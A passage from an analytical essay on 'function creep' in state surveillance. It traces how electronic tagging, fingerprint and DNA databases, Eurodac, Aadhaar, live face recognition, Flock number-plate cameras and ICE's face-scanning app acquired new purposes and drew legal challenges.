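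Most earlier research compared tagging only with imprisonment. *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2009) used the random assignment of judges in Argentina and found that people who had been on tags reoffended much less than people who had been in prison. This is a good reason to let prisoners out on tags, but not to tag people who would not have gone to prison, and advocates of wider tagging can easily treat it as support for both. The Niskanen Center's *A step in the right detection* is more careful. It suggests that redesigned programmes could serve hundreds of thousands of people under supervision, "or even millions", but calls for rigorous field trials first.

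Monitoring would probably improve attendance less among migrants than the Cook County figures suggest. The American Immigration Council, an immigrant rights group, found that 83% of immigrants outside detention attended all their hearings between 2008 and 2018. Tagging the whole group to reach the other 17% would mostly burden people who would have attended anyway.

### Britain's route

England tagged people awaiting trial before it tagged anyone convicted. In 1989 the Home Office tried curfew tags on defendants in Nottingham, North Tyneside and the London borough of Tower Hamlets, and courts used them on only 50 people in six months. Pilots with convicted offenders followed in 1995. In 1999 prisons began releasing people early on a curfew tag, which clearly replaced custody because they would otherwise still have been in prison.

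GPS tags gave monitoring a new purpose, helping to solve crimes. From 2021 the Ministry of Justice put GPS tags on burglars, robbers and thieves leaving prison in some police areas, so that staff could compare the wearers' movements with reported crimes.

Parliament allowed the Home Office to tag migrants in 2004. In 2021 tagging became mandatory, with some exceptions, for foreign offenders on immigration bail who faced deportation. In June 2022 the Home Office began a pilot that put GPS tags on up to 600 people who had arrived in small boats or by other unauthorised routes. Most of them had no criminal conviction. The Home Office wanted to find out whether tags would stop asylum seekers from losing contact with the authorities.

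In March 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Home Office's pilot of tagging migrants had broken the law. The Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive it is to track someone around the clock, whether tracking was necessary, or whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. The pilot had ended three months earlier, but the department still held the location data. The regulator ordered it to correct its assessment and warned that any further tagging on the same basis would be unlawful. The regulator did not ban the tagging of migrants, so the Home Office could try again with a proper assessment.

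Overcrowded prisons are driving the current expansion. In 2025 ministers promised up to £100 million more for tagging and said it would cover up to 22,000 more people a year, including most of those leaving prison. The Sentencing Act 2026 adds to demand by making courts suspend most sentences of a year or less. Some of the new wearers will leave prison sooner, or avoid it, because tagging is available. Others would have been released on the same day anyway, but now have to wear a tag. The official count of 28,700 people with a device in March 2026 includes both groups, and the government does not publish separate figures for them.

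### Who has to wear one

Over four decades, electronic tagging has spread to several new groups, almost all of them made up of people the state already had the power to lock up.

| Group | Early use | What else the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted offenders | New Mexico, 1983 | Prison, or ordinary probation |
| People awaiting trial | United States, 1980s; England, 1989 | Jail, or release on bail |
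| Prisoners due for release | England and Wales, 1999 | Keep them in until their release date |
| Migrants | United States, 2004 | Immigration detention, or release with check-ins |

Some governments have also tagged people who were neither serving a sentence nor awaiting trial. Wisconsin has required some sex offenders to wear a GPS tag for life, even after their sentences end. Britain introduced control orders in 2005, after its highest court ruled against detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial. It used the orders to tag suspects as a substitute for detention, and ministers could impose them on people who had not been charged with a crime.

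No country has made the general public wear electronic tags. In the United States, electronic monitoring, including phone apps, covered about one adult in 500 at its peak in 2022 and has shrunk since. Hong Kong came closest to tagging the general public in March 2020, when it began putting electronic wristbands on people arriving from abroad, whoever they were, to enforce two weeks of home quarantine. But quarantine is also a form of detention, and Hong Kong dropped the wristbands when it ended hotel and home quarantine for arrivals in 2022.

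## Fingerprints, DNA and national ID: how new purposes are added

A fingerprint or DNA profile stays searchable for as long as someone keeps it, unlike an ankle tag, which collects nothing once it comes off. Officials can therefore use the record for purposes nobody had in mind when they took it. Enrolling people is usually the slow and expensive part, and adding a new use for people already on file costs comparatively little.

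### Fingerprints in India and South Africa

Fingerprinting in colonial India began as a way to enforce contracts. *Biometric State* (Breckenridge, 2014), a history of identification in South Africa, describes how William Herschel, a British magistrate in Bengal, took a print of a road contractor's hand in the late 1850s. Herschel wanted to frighten the man out of denying their agreement later.

Catching repeat offenders was harder, because police needed to find one set of prints among thousands. The English scientist Francis Galton labelled each finger as an arch, a loop or a whorl, but too many people had the same labels. Edward Henry, who ran the Bengal police, solved the problem with two of his officers, Azizul Haque and Chandra Bose. They used only loops and whorls, and grouped the ten fingers into five pairs. Each pair has four possible combinations, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 classes, and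 clerks could file those in a cabinet with 32 rows and 32 columns. From mid-1897, prison officials across British India had to fingerprint prisoners under this system.

By 1900 officials in India were also using prints for pensions, advances to opium growers, property documents, medical examinations, plague controls and migration. Many of these people could not sign their names, and a thumbprint made it harder for someone else to collect their pensions. Officials mostly checked a single thumbprint against one person's record. Galton thought it a pity to stop there, because prints from even three fingers would let the state build a searchable register.

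The gold-mining companies around Johannesburg wanted to trace African workers who deserted and came back under another name. In July 1900 the British government sent Henry to South Africa. Kwet notes in *The Golden Age of Racial Surveillance* that experiments in fingerprinting often travelled between British colonies in this way. In October 1901 a new office began fingerprinting the tens of thousands of men who applied to work on the goldfields.

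Henry's filing system proved too slow and expensive for numbers like these. Clerks classified only the prints of men with a conviction and men whose employers had reported them as deserters. They filed the rest, soon hundreds of thousands, by pass number, so nobody could search them by fingerprint. Police still jailed any African man who had no valid pass and held him for a week while officials looked for his prints, well before the state could reliably identify people. Breckenridge says this procedure rarely worked as designed.

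The neighbouring colony of Natal fingerprinted all Indian labourers who arrived in Durban on fixed contracts, Africans convicted of offences, and Africans who applied for jobs in the police and prisons. By 1910 its police had 350,000 sets of prints, in a population of just over a million.

In 1904 Mohandas Gandhi, then a lawyer in South Africa, proposed thumbprints on financial documents signed by Indians in Natal, to protect illiterate workers from fraud. He turned against fingerprinting after 1906, when the government of the Transvaal, the province around Johannesburg, planned to make every Indian there give all ten prints. But in January 1908 he urged Indians to register voluntarily, believing that they could withdraw their consent later. They could not do so, and the controls built on those records lasted until the end of the 1960s. Breckenridge nevertheless credits Gandhi's campaign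 against fingerprinting with ending plans for large-scale schemes in India and making South African officials wary of universal registration for about 30 years.

In the 1950s the apartheid government set out to fingerprint every African adult and issue each one with a book recording their jobs, taxes and where they lived. In January 1981 it decided to fingerprint white, Indian and Coloured people too (Coloured was the official term for people of mixed descent). The African National Congress, the main anti-apartheid movement, had been bombing fuel refineries, banks and railway stations, and some of the bombers were white. The government wanted to stop saboteurs from using false papers. A fingerprinted identity book for all races followed in 1986. The *Sowetan*, a black newspaper, remarked that whites had "just realised that fingerprinting civilians is humiliating". The 16 million sets of prints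 that officials had collected to enforce the pass laws became the foundation of the new national register.

In South Africa, monitoring spread from a targeted population to nearly everyone over eight decades. The last step came when the government began to fear some of its white citizens. Breckenridge treats South Africa as an exception, because the United States and Argentina were similarly keen on fingerprinting but never built a system as centralised.

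Fingerprinting in South Africa has also helped people receive welfare. In the late 1980s officials began using fingerprints to pay old-age pensions in KwaZulu, one of the territories that apartheid had set aside for black South Africans, which had hardly any rural administration. The elected governments that followed used the same method to pay welfare grants, and the number of recipients grew from about two million to more than 14 million. Politicians decided to spend the money, but fingerprints gave them a way to pay people without bank accounts or reliable documents.

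### DNA from people the courts never convicted

The UK opened its National DNA Database in April 1995. In England and Wales, police could take a mouth swab from anyone charged with a recordable offence, which broadly means one that can lead to prison. The laboratory turned the swab into a profile, a short string of numbers taken from a few places in the person's DNA, and kept the swab. Keeping it left more room for new purposes, because a stored swab can be tested for almost anything, while a profile is useful for little except identifying people and their relatives. If a court acquitted the person or prosecutors dropped the case, the police had to destroy both the swab and the profile.

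The police didn't always destroy DNA profiles when they should have. In 2000 the Court of Appeal considered two cases, a rape and a murder, in which police had found the suspect through a profile they should already have destroyed. It ruled out the evidence in both, and a man convicted of murder went free. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, later decided that judges could admit such evidence. Parliament understandably didn't want another case like these, and the Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 let the police keep samples and profiles whatever the outcome, including those they had been keeping unlawfully. As with burglary in Denmark, legislators approved a practice that had already begun.

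The Criminal Justice Act 2003 then allowed police to take a DNA sample when they arrested someone, rather than only after a charge. Together, the two laws meant that an arrest for shoplifting could put someone on the database for life, even if the police released them the same day. By 2008 the database held the profiles of more than four million people, roughly 850,000 of whom had no conviction. In 2009 the Human Genetics Commission, which advised the government, cited an estimate that three-quarters of black men aged 18 to 35 were on the database.

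The official purpose of solving crimes barely changed during this expansion, but police began searching the database in a new way. In 2003 someone threw a brick from a motorway bridge in Surrey and killed a lorry driver. The DNA on the brick matched nobody on the database, so police looked for profiles similar enough to belong to a relative. They found one, which led them to Craig Harman, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2004. A search like this makes people suspects because a brother or parent gave a sample, even if they never gave one themselves.

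Two people from Sheffield challenged the rules. Police arrested one, known as S, for attempted robbery when he was 11, and a court acquitted him. The other, Michael Marper, was charged with harassing his partner, but prosecutors dropped the case after the couple reconciled. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA, and both lost in the British courts. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, decided on December 4, 2008, all 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights found that keeping the records violated the right to private life.

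The government told the court that the pre-2001 rules would have required it to destroy about 200,000 of the profiles on the database. Around 8,500 of these had matched DNA from crime scenes, in connection with some 14,000 offences, including 114 murders and 116 rapes. The judges accepted that the database helped to solve crimes. But they pointed out that a match doesn't necessarily lead to a conviction, and that the figures didn't show how many of the matches had depended on keeping everybody's records indefinitely. They objected most to the blanket nature of the power, which applied regardless of the person's age or the seriousness of the alleged offence. Scotland already kept the DNA of unconvicted adults only if they had faced proceedings for a violent or sexual offence, and then for three years unless a court extended the period.

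The judgment took almost five years to change the database. The Labour government proposed to keep most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years, then lost the 2010 election. Its successor passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which is close to the Scottish model. By the time the main provisions came into force in October 2013, officials had deleted more than 1.7 million profiles and destroyed more than 7 million stored samples. Laboratories must now normally destroy even a convicted person's sample within six months.

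The deletions don't seem to have reduced detection much. In the years that followed, more than 60% of new crime-scene profiles still matched someone on the database. The deletions probably left some crimes unsolved, but the match rate can't identify which ones. The reversal was partial, because police can still keep the profiles of most convicted adults indefinitely. The Strasbourg court criticised that practice too in 2020, in the case of a man from Northern Ireland convicted of drink-driving.

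### Eurodac: from asylum claims to policing

Passports in Europe also contain biometric data, but Breckenridge observes that public concern about privacy led governments to restrict how they could use it. Migrants have had less protection.

The European Union started Eurodac, a shared fingerprint database, in January 2003. Under EU rules, one country, often the one where an asylum seeker first arrived, is responsible for examining the claim. Without a shared record, officials in Germany had no simple way to tell whether an applicant had already claimed asylum in Italy. According to a Université Côte d'Azur guide, member states had to send the fingerprints of every applicant aged 14 or over within 72 hours.

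A revised regulation in 2013 opened the database to police forces and to Europol, the EU's police agency, from July 2015. They could search it only in cases of terrorism or other serious crime, and only after trying their own fingerprint databases and certain others. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had objected in 2012 that nobody had shown a need for this. The argument for access is that a suspect or victim who has recently arrived in Europe may have no other record there. The argument against it is that asylum seekers had to give their fingerprints and now run a risk, which most citizens don't, of being matched to a crime scene, correctly or not. At first, police made only some hundreds of searches a year across Europe.

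The third version of Eurodac went live on June 12, 2026, under a regulation the EU adopted in 2024. The Council of the EU lists the changes on its *Eurodac* page, and UODO, Poland's data protection authority, describes the new version as a broader tool of migration and asylum policy.

| | 2003 | From July 2015 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Assigning asylum claims | Assigning asylum claims; police searches in serious cases | Wider migration control; police searches under simpler rules |
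| People stored | Asylum applicants and irregular border-crossers | The same groups | Also people resettled from abroad, rescued at sea or found staying illegally |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and face images |
| Storage for irregular border-crossers | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |

The third column shows that one rule became stricter in 2013, when the storage period for people caught crossing a border fell by six months. The 2024 regulation made that period longer than it had been before the cut. It also adds names, dates of birth, nationalities and copies of identity documents, and it lets a country flag someone as a possible security threat. Asylum applicants' data stays on file for ten years, as before. From June 2029 countries will also have to register people under temporary protection, a status the EU gives to large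 groups fleeing a war, although the guide from Université Côte d'Azur says Ukrainians are exempt.

Officials justify including young children as a way to protect them. Some children disappear from reception centres or arrive with adults who are not their parents, and fingerprints taken in one country may help authorities in another identify them. According to Biometric Update's *EU adds face photos to Eurodac fingerprint database*, negotiators had agreed on a minimum age of six by 2018. They ruled out force against minors but allowed "a 'proportionate degree of coercion'" as a last resort, which suggests they expected some children to refuse. They also wanted to detect people moving between member states, and children's records are equally useful for that.

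eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation*, an announcement by the agency that runs the system, says that Eurodac is now connected to a common identity repository, a shared biometric matching service and a search portal. These let authorised officials check several EU databases on borders, migration and security without searching each one separately. The launch did not go smoothly. The Star's *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026) reports technical trouble in the Netherlands and says that several countries lacked the infrastructure for the new screening procedures, though one person it quotes called the glitches normal and said that member states were gradually connecting. So the legal powers apply across the EU, but in the first weeks their use probably varied a good deal between countries.

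Eurodac's purposes grew more than those of the British DNA database, yet after 23 years it still doesn't enrol EU citizens. Whether its growth counts as function creep is debatable. Governments announced each change and legislators voted on it, so by Koops's definition the growth looks more like open innovation, although the people whose fingerprints Eurodac holds could not vote for those legislators.

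### Aadhaar: for everyone from the start

India's government set up the Aadhaar programme in 2009 to give every resident, rather than a targeted group, a 12-digit number linked to ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph. Enrolment was voluntary, and the main official reason for the programme was welfare. Many poor Indians had no document that officials would accept, and middlemen collected food and wages in the names of people who were dead or had never existed. Breckenridge notes that the number itself did not entitle its holder to anything, and that no law had established the scheme by the end of 2013.

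Aadhaar was always meant for everyone, so it could spread only by gaining new purposes and becoming harder to refuse. In September 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for not having a number. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 let the government demand the number for welfare benefits and let companies use it to establish a person's identity "for any purpose". In 2017 the government required people to link their numbers to their tax records, bank accounts and mobile phone numbers. By 2018 about 1.2 billion people had enrolled, and it would have been difficult to lead an ordinary life without a number.

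On September 26, 2018, the Supreme Court upheld the Act four to one but limited its uses. The government could still require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax, but no longer for bank accounts or phones, and the judges struck down the provision that let companies use the system. They reasoned that making every account holder link an Aadhaar number in order to catch money launderers treated the whole population as suspects. They also ruled that schools could not require Aadhaar for admission, and cut how long the authorities could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months. The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the entire Act.

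Within a year, Parliament partly reopened the system through a 2019 amendment that let banks and phone companies check customers against Aadhaar if the customer agreed, but required them to accept other documents too. In January 2025 the government let other private businesses apply for access, such as those in travel, hospitality, online shopping and health care. This use is also voluntary, but so was Aadhaar itself before 2017. By 2025 the system handled more than two billion identity checks a month.

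Whether Aadhaar improves the delivery of benefits depends on how officials use it. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran large randomised trials of biometric welfare payments in two Indian states. Andhra Pradesh used its own biometric smartcards but did not require them. People there got their wages from a public works programme faster, and officials stole less. Jharkhand required Aadhaar fingerprint checks for subsidised food. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their subsidised food on average. When the state later used the transaction records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food people received. These results make the official case for Aadhaar much stronger as an argument for offering biometric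 identification than for requiring it.

### American immigration rules and the citizens they reach

American law has long required most foreigners who stay in the country to register and give fingerprints, but people who had crossed the border undetected had no obvious form to fill in. The Department of Homeland Security created one by rule in March 2025. *Alien Registration Form and Evidence of Registration* (2026), from the department's immigration benefits agency, USCIS, made the rule final on June 29, 2026. The agency wants better information about where unregistered immigrants are and whether they have criminal records or links to terrorism. These are ordinary government aims, but the first gives anyone who fears deportation a good reason not to register. USCIS also asked for comments, until August 28, on ending or replacing the fingerprint exemption for some temporary visitors.

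US border rules still treat citizens and noncitizens differently. Since December 26, 2025, the government has been able to photograph foreigners whenever they enter or leave by any authorised route, and to demand other biometrics, including fingerprints and DNA. US citizens may opt out of being photographed, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues rule to collect facial images and biometric information of noncitizens*.

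On November 3, 2025, DHS proposed a wider rule that would let its immigration agency require biometrics from anyone connected with an application, at any age. The Korea Daily's *USCIS Wants Your DNA, Voice, and Eyes* explains that this would include US citizens who sponsor a relative. The agency now uses DNA tests to check family relationships. Under the proposal, it would also keep the results and could share them with the police. It could check immigrants' biometrics repeatedly under what it calls continuous vetting. Biometric Update's *USCIS seeks to revive broaden biometric data collection for immigrants* gives the official estimate that the proposal would cover 1.12 million more people a year, at an annual cost of about $231 million, or roughly $200 each.

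The proposal has some sensible reasons behind it. In most cases, American law bars people convicted of certain crimes against children from sponsoring relatives, and fingerprints would catch an offender who applied under another name. *DHS Quietly Withdraws Two Key Immigration Integrity Regulations*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that campaigns for lower immigration, argues that names and dates of birth are unreliable and easy to fake. But checking whether a sponsor has a record requires only one search, so the need for that check doesn't explain why the agency should store DNA results or share them with the police.

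The same centre says that the Obama administration first listed the idea as a planned regulation. The first Trump administration proposed it in 2020, and the Biden administration dropped it in May 2021, according to USCIS's *Collection and Use of Biometrics by U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services; Withdrawal* (2021). The Electronic Privacy Information Center and others opposed the 2025 version before comments closed on January 2, 2026. An undated update from the immigration services firm Envoy Global, *USCIS Proposes Rule Expands Biometrics Collection Authority*, lists no final rule since then.

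## Live face recognition and number-plate cameras: scanning everyone to find a few

A street camera compares each passer-by with a watchlist, the set of people the system is looking for. It can therefore scan half a million people without enrolling any of them, whereas a fingerprint database grows only when somebody takes another set of prints.

Live face recognition scans everyone who passes the cameras as soon as police switch it on, however short the watchlist. It can spread further if police add names to the watchlist, put up more cameras, or start keeping records of people not on the list.

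### How British police use it

London's Metropolitan Police first tested live face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it in ordinary policing since 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Officers usually park a van with cameras in a busy street and put up signs. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes the rest of the procedure. Software makes a template of each passing face and scores how similar it is to the templates on a watchlist. If no score reaches the threshold, the system deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs the face on the officers' screens. Otherwise, officers compare the passer-by's image with the watchlist image and decide whether to stop the person.

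The watchlist includes people wanted by the police or the courts, people on bail and missing people. National guidance from 2022 also lets forces add victims and witnesses in some circumstances. The Met's lists have grown from about 7,000 people at one deployment in 2020 to more than 15,000 by 2025.

Some people on the list are not suspected of any new offence. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking court orders or registration rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 had apparently done nothing wrong that day. Checking on them may well be sensible, but it serves a different purpose from catching fugitives.

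### What the police have to show for it

In 2025 the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, about three for every 10,000 faces. The force counted 12 false alerts, roughly one for every 290,000 faces, and none led to an arrest. That rate is low enough for most alerts to be right even though very few passers-by are on the watchlist.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests from the start of 2024 to April 2026. About a quarter were for violence against women and girls, and more than 1,400 people had been charged or cautioned. The force says 80% of Londoners support the technology. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that the cameras find dangerous people quickly and save officers' time, which is plausible when the alternative is relying on officers to recognise one face among thousands.

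The Met also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. It mounted them on street furniture such as lampposts, and staff monitored them remotely while officers waited nearby. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%.

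The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they prevent crime. The Met chose Croydon partly because crime there was high, and unusually high figures often fall without any intervention. London also recorded its lowest murder rate around this time, so crime may have been falling for other reasons. Comparing Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras would help to separate these effects.

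Other forces have had different results. Railway police in London spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but made no arrests directly from face recognition and got one false match (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). Police in Sussex scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all correct (Biometric Update, *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*). Even accurate software is of little use if the people on the watchlist don't walk past the camera.

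### Who gets stopped by mistake

In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that tries to protect young people from violence. The face recognition system had matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The Met later paid him a settlement. A false alert can lead to a frightening encounter like this one without being included in a count of wrongful arrests.

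Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual figures to September 2025 involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance about one time in 18, so luck would be a reasonable explanation. If a quarter were Black, it would happen about one time in 2,400. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because people are more likely to be mistaken for someone who looks like them.

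The match threshold may also make a difference. The Met typically sets it at 0.64 and never below 0.6, and says the National Physical Laboratory found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at those settings. That supports the Met's explanation, although a laboratory test can't reproduce every crowd and watchlist.

### More vans, and a law still to come

Thirteen police forces had used live face recognition by late 2025, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*. The government has since put £11 million into tripling the number of face recognition vans. RUSI's *Police.AI*, from a British security think tank, puts the expansion at 40 more vans. The Met has kept its cameras in Croydon and plans fixed ones in the West End and Soho, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Met Police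 deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that permanent cameras are due on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026.

No British statute deals specifically with live face recognition. Police use it under their general powers, subject to data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide where to use it and whom to put on the watchlist.

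Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, made a similar argument against the Met. The force had rewritten its policy after they sued, but they said it still let officers choose almost any busy part of London. The High Court had to decide whether the policy made the use of the cameras "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it". On April 21, 2026, it ruled that the policy was clear enough and rejected the claim that officers had too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras, according to Local Government Lawyer.

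The ruling is narrower than the Met's celebration of it suggests. The judges did not decide whether scanning millions of people to make a thousand arrests is proportionate, because Thompson and Carlo did not ask them to. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

On November 4, 2026, the government promised a specific law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes rules for police and other public bodies, and a new independent regulator that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology if it broke the rules. Police would have to act on intelligence and use the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. That test might rule out a quiet village, but with 15,000 people on a watchlist, police could meet it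 on Oxford Street on almost any afternoon.

William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality and whether the regulator would have enough money. As of mid-November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament, which is to contain the new rules.

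Rowley has argued that police shouldn't have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new tool. Cardoso (2026), writing for the campaign group Liberty in *Police use of AI*, agrees that waiting each time would be impractical, and concludes that Britain needs one general law to cover new tools as they appear. That seems better than waiting or having no law. But the cameras are spreading before such a law is in place, and Parliament will find it harder to refuse a system that already leads to arrests every week.

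### Number-plate cameras that remember

The American company Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates. It marketed them first to gated communities and then to police, according to Techdirt, a technology blog that is very critical of the company. It now has more than 100,000 cameras across the United States. Each camera records every passing plate and compares it with "hotlists" of vehicles that police are looking for. Police want the cameras mainly to find stolen cars and wanted or missing people, and a number plate is often their best lead.

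Flock's cameras also keep records of cars that are on no list, usually for 30 days, so an officer can look up where a car has been even if nobody was looking for it at the time. The Met's system, by contrast, doesn't keep face templates of people who match nobody on its list, so officers can't search them later.

A town may buy a few cameras to tackle local car theft and end up contributing to a national system. Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, explains that Flock lets police departments open their records to other departments across the country. An officer in Texas can then search records from cameras in Illinois without asking anyone there. Each department that joins makes the network more useful to the others, so how a local camera is used comes to depend on what officers elsewhere want to investigate.

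Immigration enforcement is the best-documented new purpose. In May 2025, journalists found that local officers were running national searches for ICE. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an ACLU lawyer who says ICE agents have obtained thousands of searches just by asking local police. More than 2,300 police departments help ICE in some way, which can include sharing Flock data, according to *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026). Police can also look for immigrants without searching past records, by using one of the hotlists that cameras check automatically, as Maass (2026) found in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*

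Flock points out that it has no contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, unlike its major competitors. It also has safeguards meant to restrict searches that mention immigration. But an officer can type in a different reason, and the ACLU lawyer has seen searches with the reasons "investigation", "hehehe" and "LOL". Journalists used the search logs to discover the immigration searches, but the logs can't show how many others there were, because an officer can hide a search's purpose by giving a vague reason.

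In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched for a woman using more than 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal. The officer gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records released later showed that his officers had opened an investigation into the death of the fetus and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. Some of those searches may have concerned real crimes, but for others officers gave only the protest as the reason.

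### The Moscow metro

Russian police have used face recognition to find people because of their politics. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of his one-man protest online, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of its cameras. A court fined him for failing to give notice of the demonstration.

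Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, describe the metro's system, Sfera, as a way to pay fares by face that the authorities later turned against protesters. The dates don't fit that account very well, because police use came first. Moscow opened its fare service, Face Pay, to all metro passengers in October 2021, more than two years after Glukhin's arrest. Face Pay may still have made passengers more comfortable with the cameras and given the authorities more photographs.

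By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to one count that Sania and colleagues cite. Many Muscovites who had protested in the past also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. Police thus went from arresting people for protesting to arresting people who might protest. A 2022 Russian law on biometric data exempts police and the security services from its restrictions.

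In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression and his right to private life. The judges objected to the use of such an intrusive technology, under rules with few safeguards, to find and arrest a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence. They did not ban live face recognition. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that the court could still hear the case after Russia left its jurisdiction in September 2022 because Glukhin had complained before then.

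The ruling seems to have done little for passengers in Moscow, but it matters more in countries that still accept the court's authority, including Britain. Using cameras to find a rape suspect is very different from what happened to Glukhin, but a British force that scanned a peaceful march for people wanted over minor offences would be much closer to it. Carlo, who often attends protests, brought her part of the London case because of that possibility.

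### ICE's phone app

In 2025, ICE agents began using an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs one person, and the software looks for that face in government databases holding some 200 million images, according to the news site 404 Media. Unlike live face recognition, the app scans few people, but it could identify a large share of the population. The images include photographs that border officers take of travellers, so many of them show US citizens. Police in South Wales and Gwent also have an app for identifying people on the street.

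According to an internal Department of Homeland Security document, agents do not let people refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs from scans for 15 years, including those of citizens. Agents need grounds to stop someone, but those grounds can be weak. In September 2025 the US Supreme Court let agents in Los Angeles resume stops that a lower court had barred because they relied only on factors such as apparent ethnicity, language and type of work. Citizens who look or sound like immigrants are therefore more likely to be scanned than other citizens.

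A wrong match can have serious consequences. The senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee said ICE officials had told him that they treat a match as a "definitive" finding about a person's status, and that an agent may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. In one Oregon case, agents scanned a woman twice and the app returned a different wrong name each time.

Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026 over its enforcement methods, including the app, which they said agents had used more than 100,000 times. Congress had not passed a law specifically on face recognition by federal agents, so the app's legality depended on general immigration powers, privacy rules and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. In June, ICE wanted to give its face recognition technology to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand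 Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

Records about a person can also pass from one agency to another. Court documents from Maine show how ICE's data on people can be used to screen travellers at the border (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). Someone ICE recorded in the street could therefore face questions at an airport years later.

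### Four systems compared

| | Who is scanned | Purposes | Grounds for singling someone out | Records of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK live face recognition | Everyone who passes | Finding wanted and missing people; checking on sex offenders | A place on the watchlist | Templates deleted at once |
| Flock | Every passing car | Local crime; also immigration, protests and an abortion case | A place on a hotlist, or a reason typed by an officer | Usually kept for 30 days |
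| Moscow metro | Passengers | Security and fares; also detaining protesters | Past protest can be enough | Police exempt from limits on keeping data |
| Mobile Fortify | People whom agents choose to scan, including citizens | Immigration enforcement | An agent's decision to stop and scan | Photographs kept for 15 years |

The British system has mostly spread to more people, through more vans and longer watchlists. The Flock and Moscow metro systems are now also used for purposes that many of the people they scan would never have agreed to. With Flock, stored records and a search tool shared by many agencies were enough for this to happen without an authoritarian government or a new law.

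Deleting templates therefore limits the British system more than the length of its watchlist does, because police can't find a new use for data they no longer have. But British forces already run more than 25,000 face searches a month on recorded images, and Statewatch's *England and Wales* reports that every force in the two countries will soon have new face recognition software. Webster expects the technology to become part of existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones. Police could then scan many more streets without buying more vans.

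## Predictive policing: acting on weaker grounds for suspicion

Police usually put people on a watchlist for something they have done or are suspected of doing. Risk scores give police a different reason by rating how closely a person's records resemble those of people who later shot someone, were shot or were exploited. The person scored may have committed no crime and has no specific accusation to deny.

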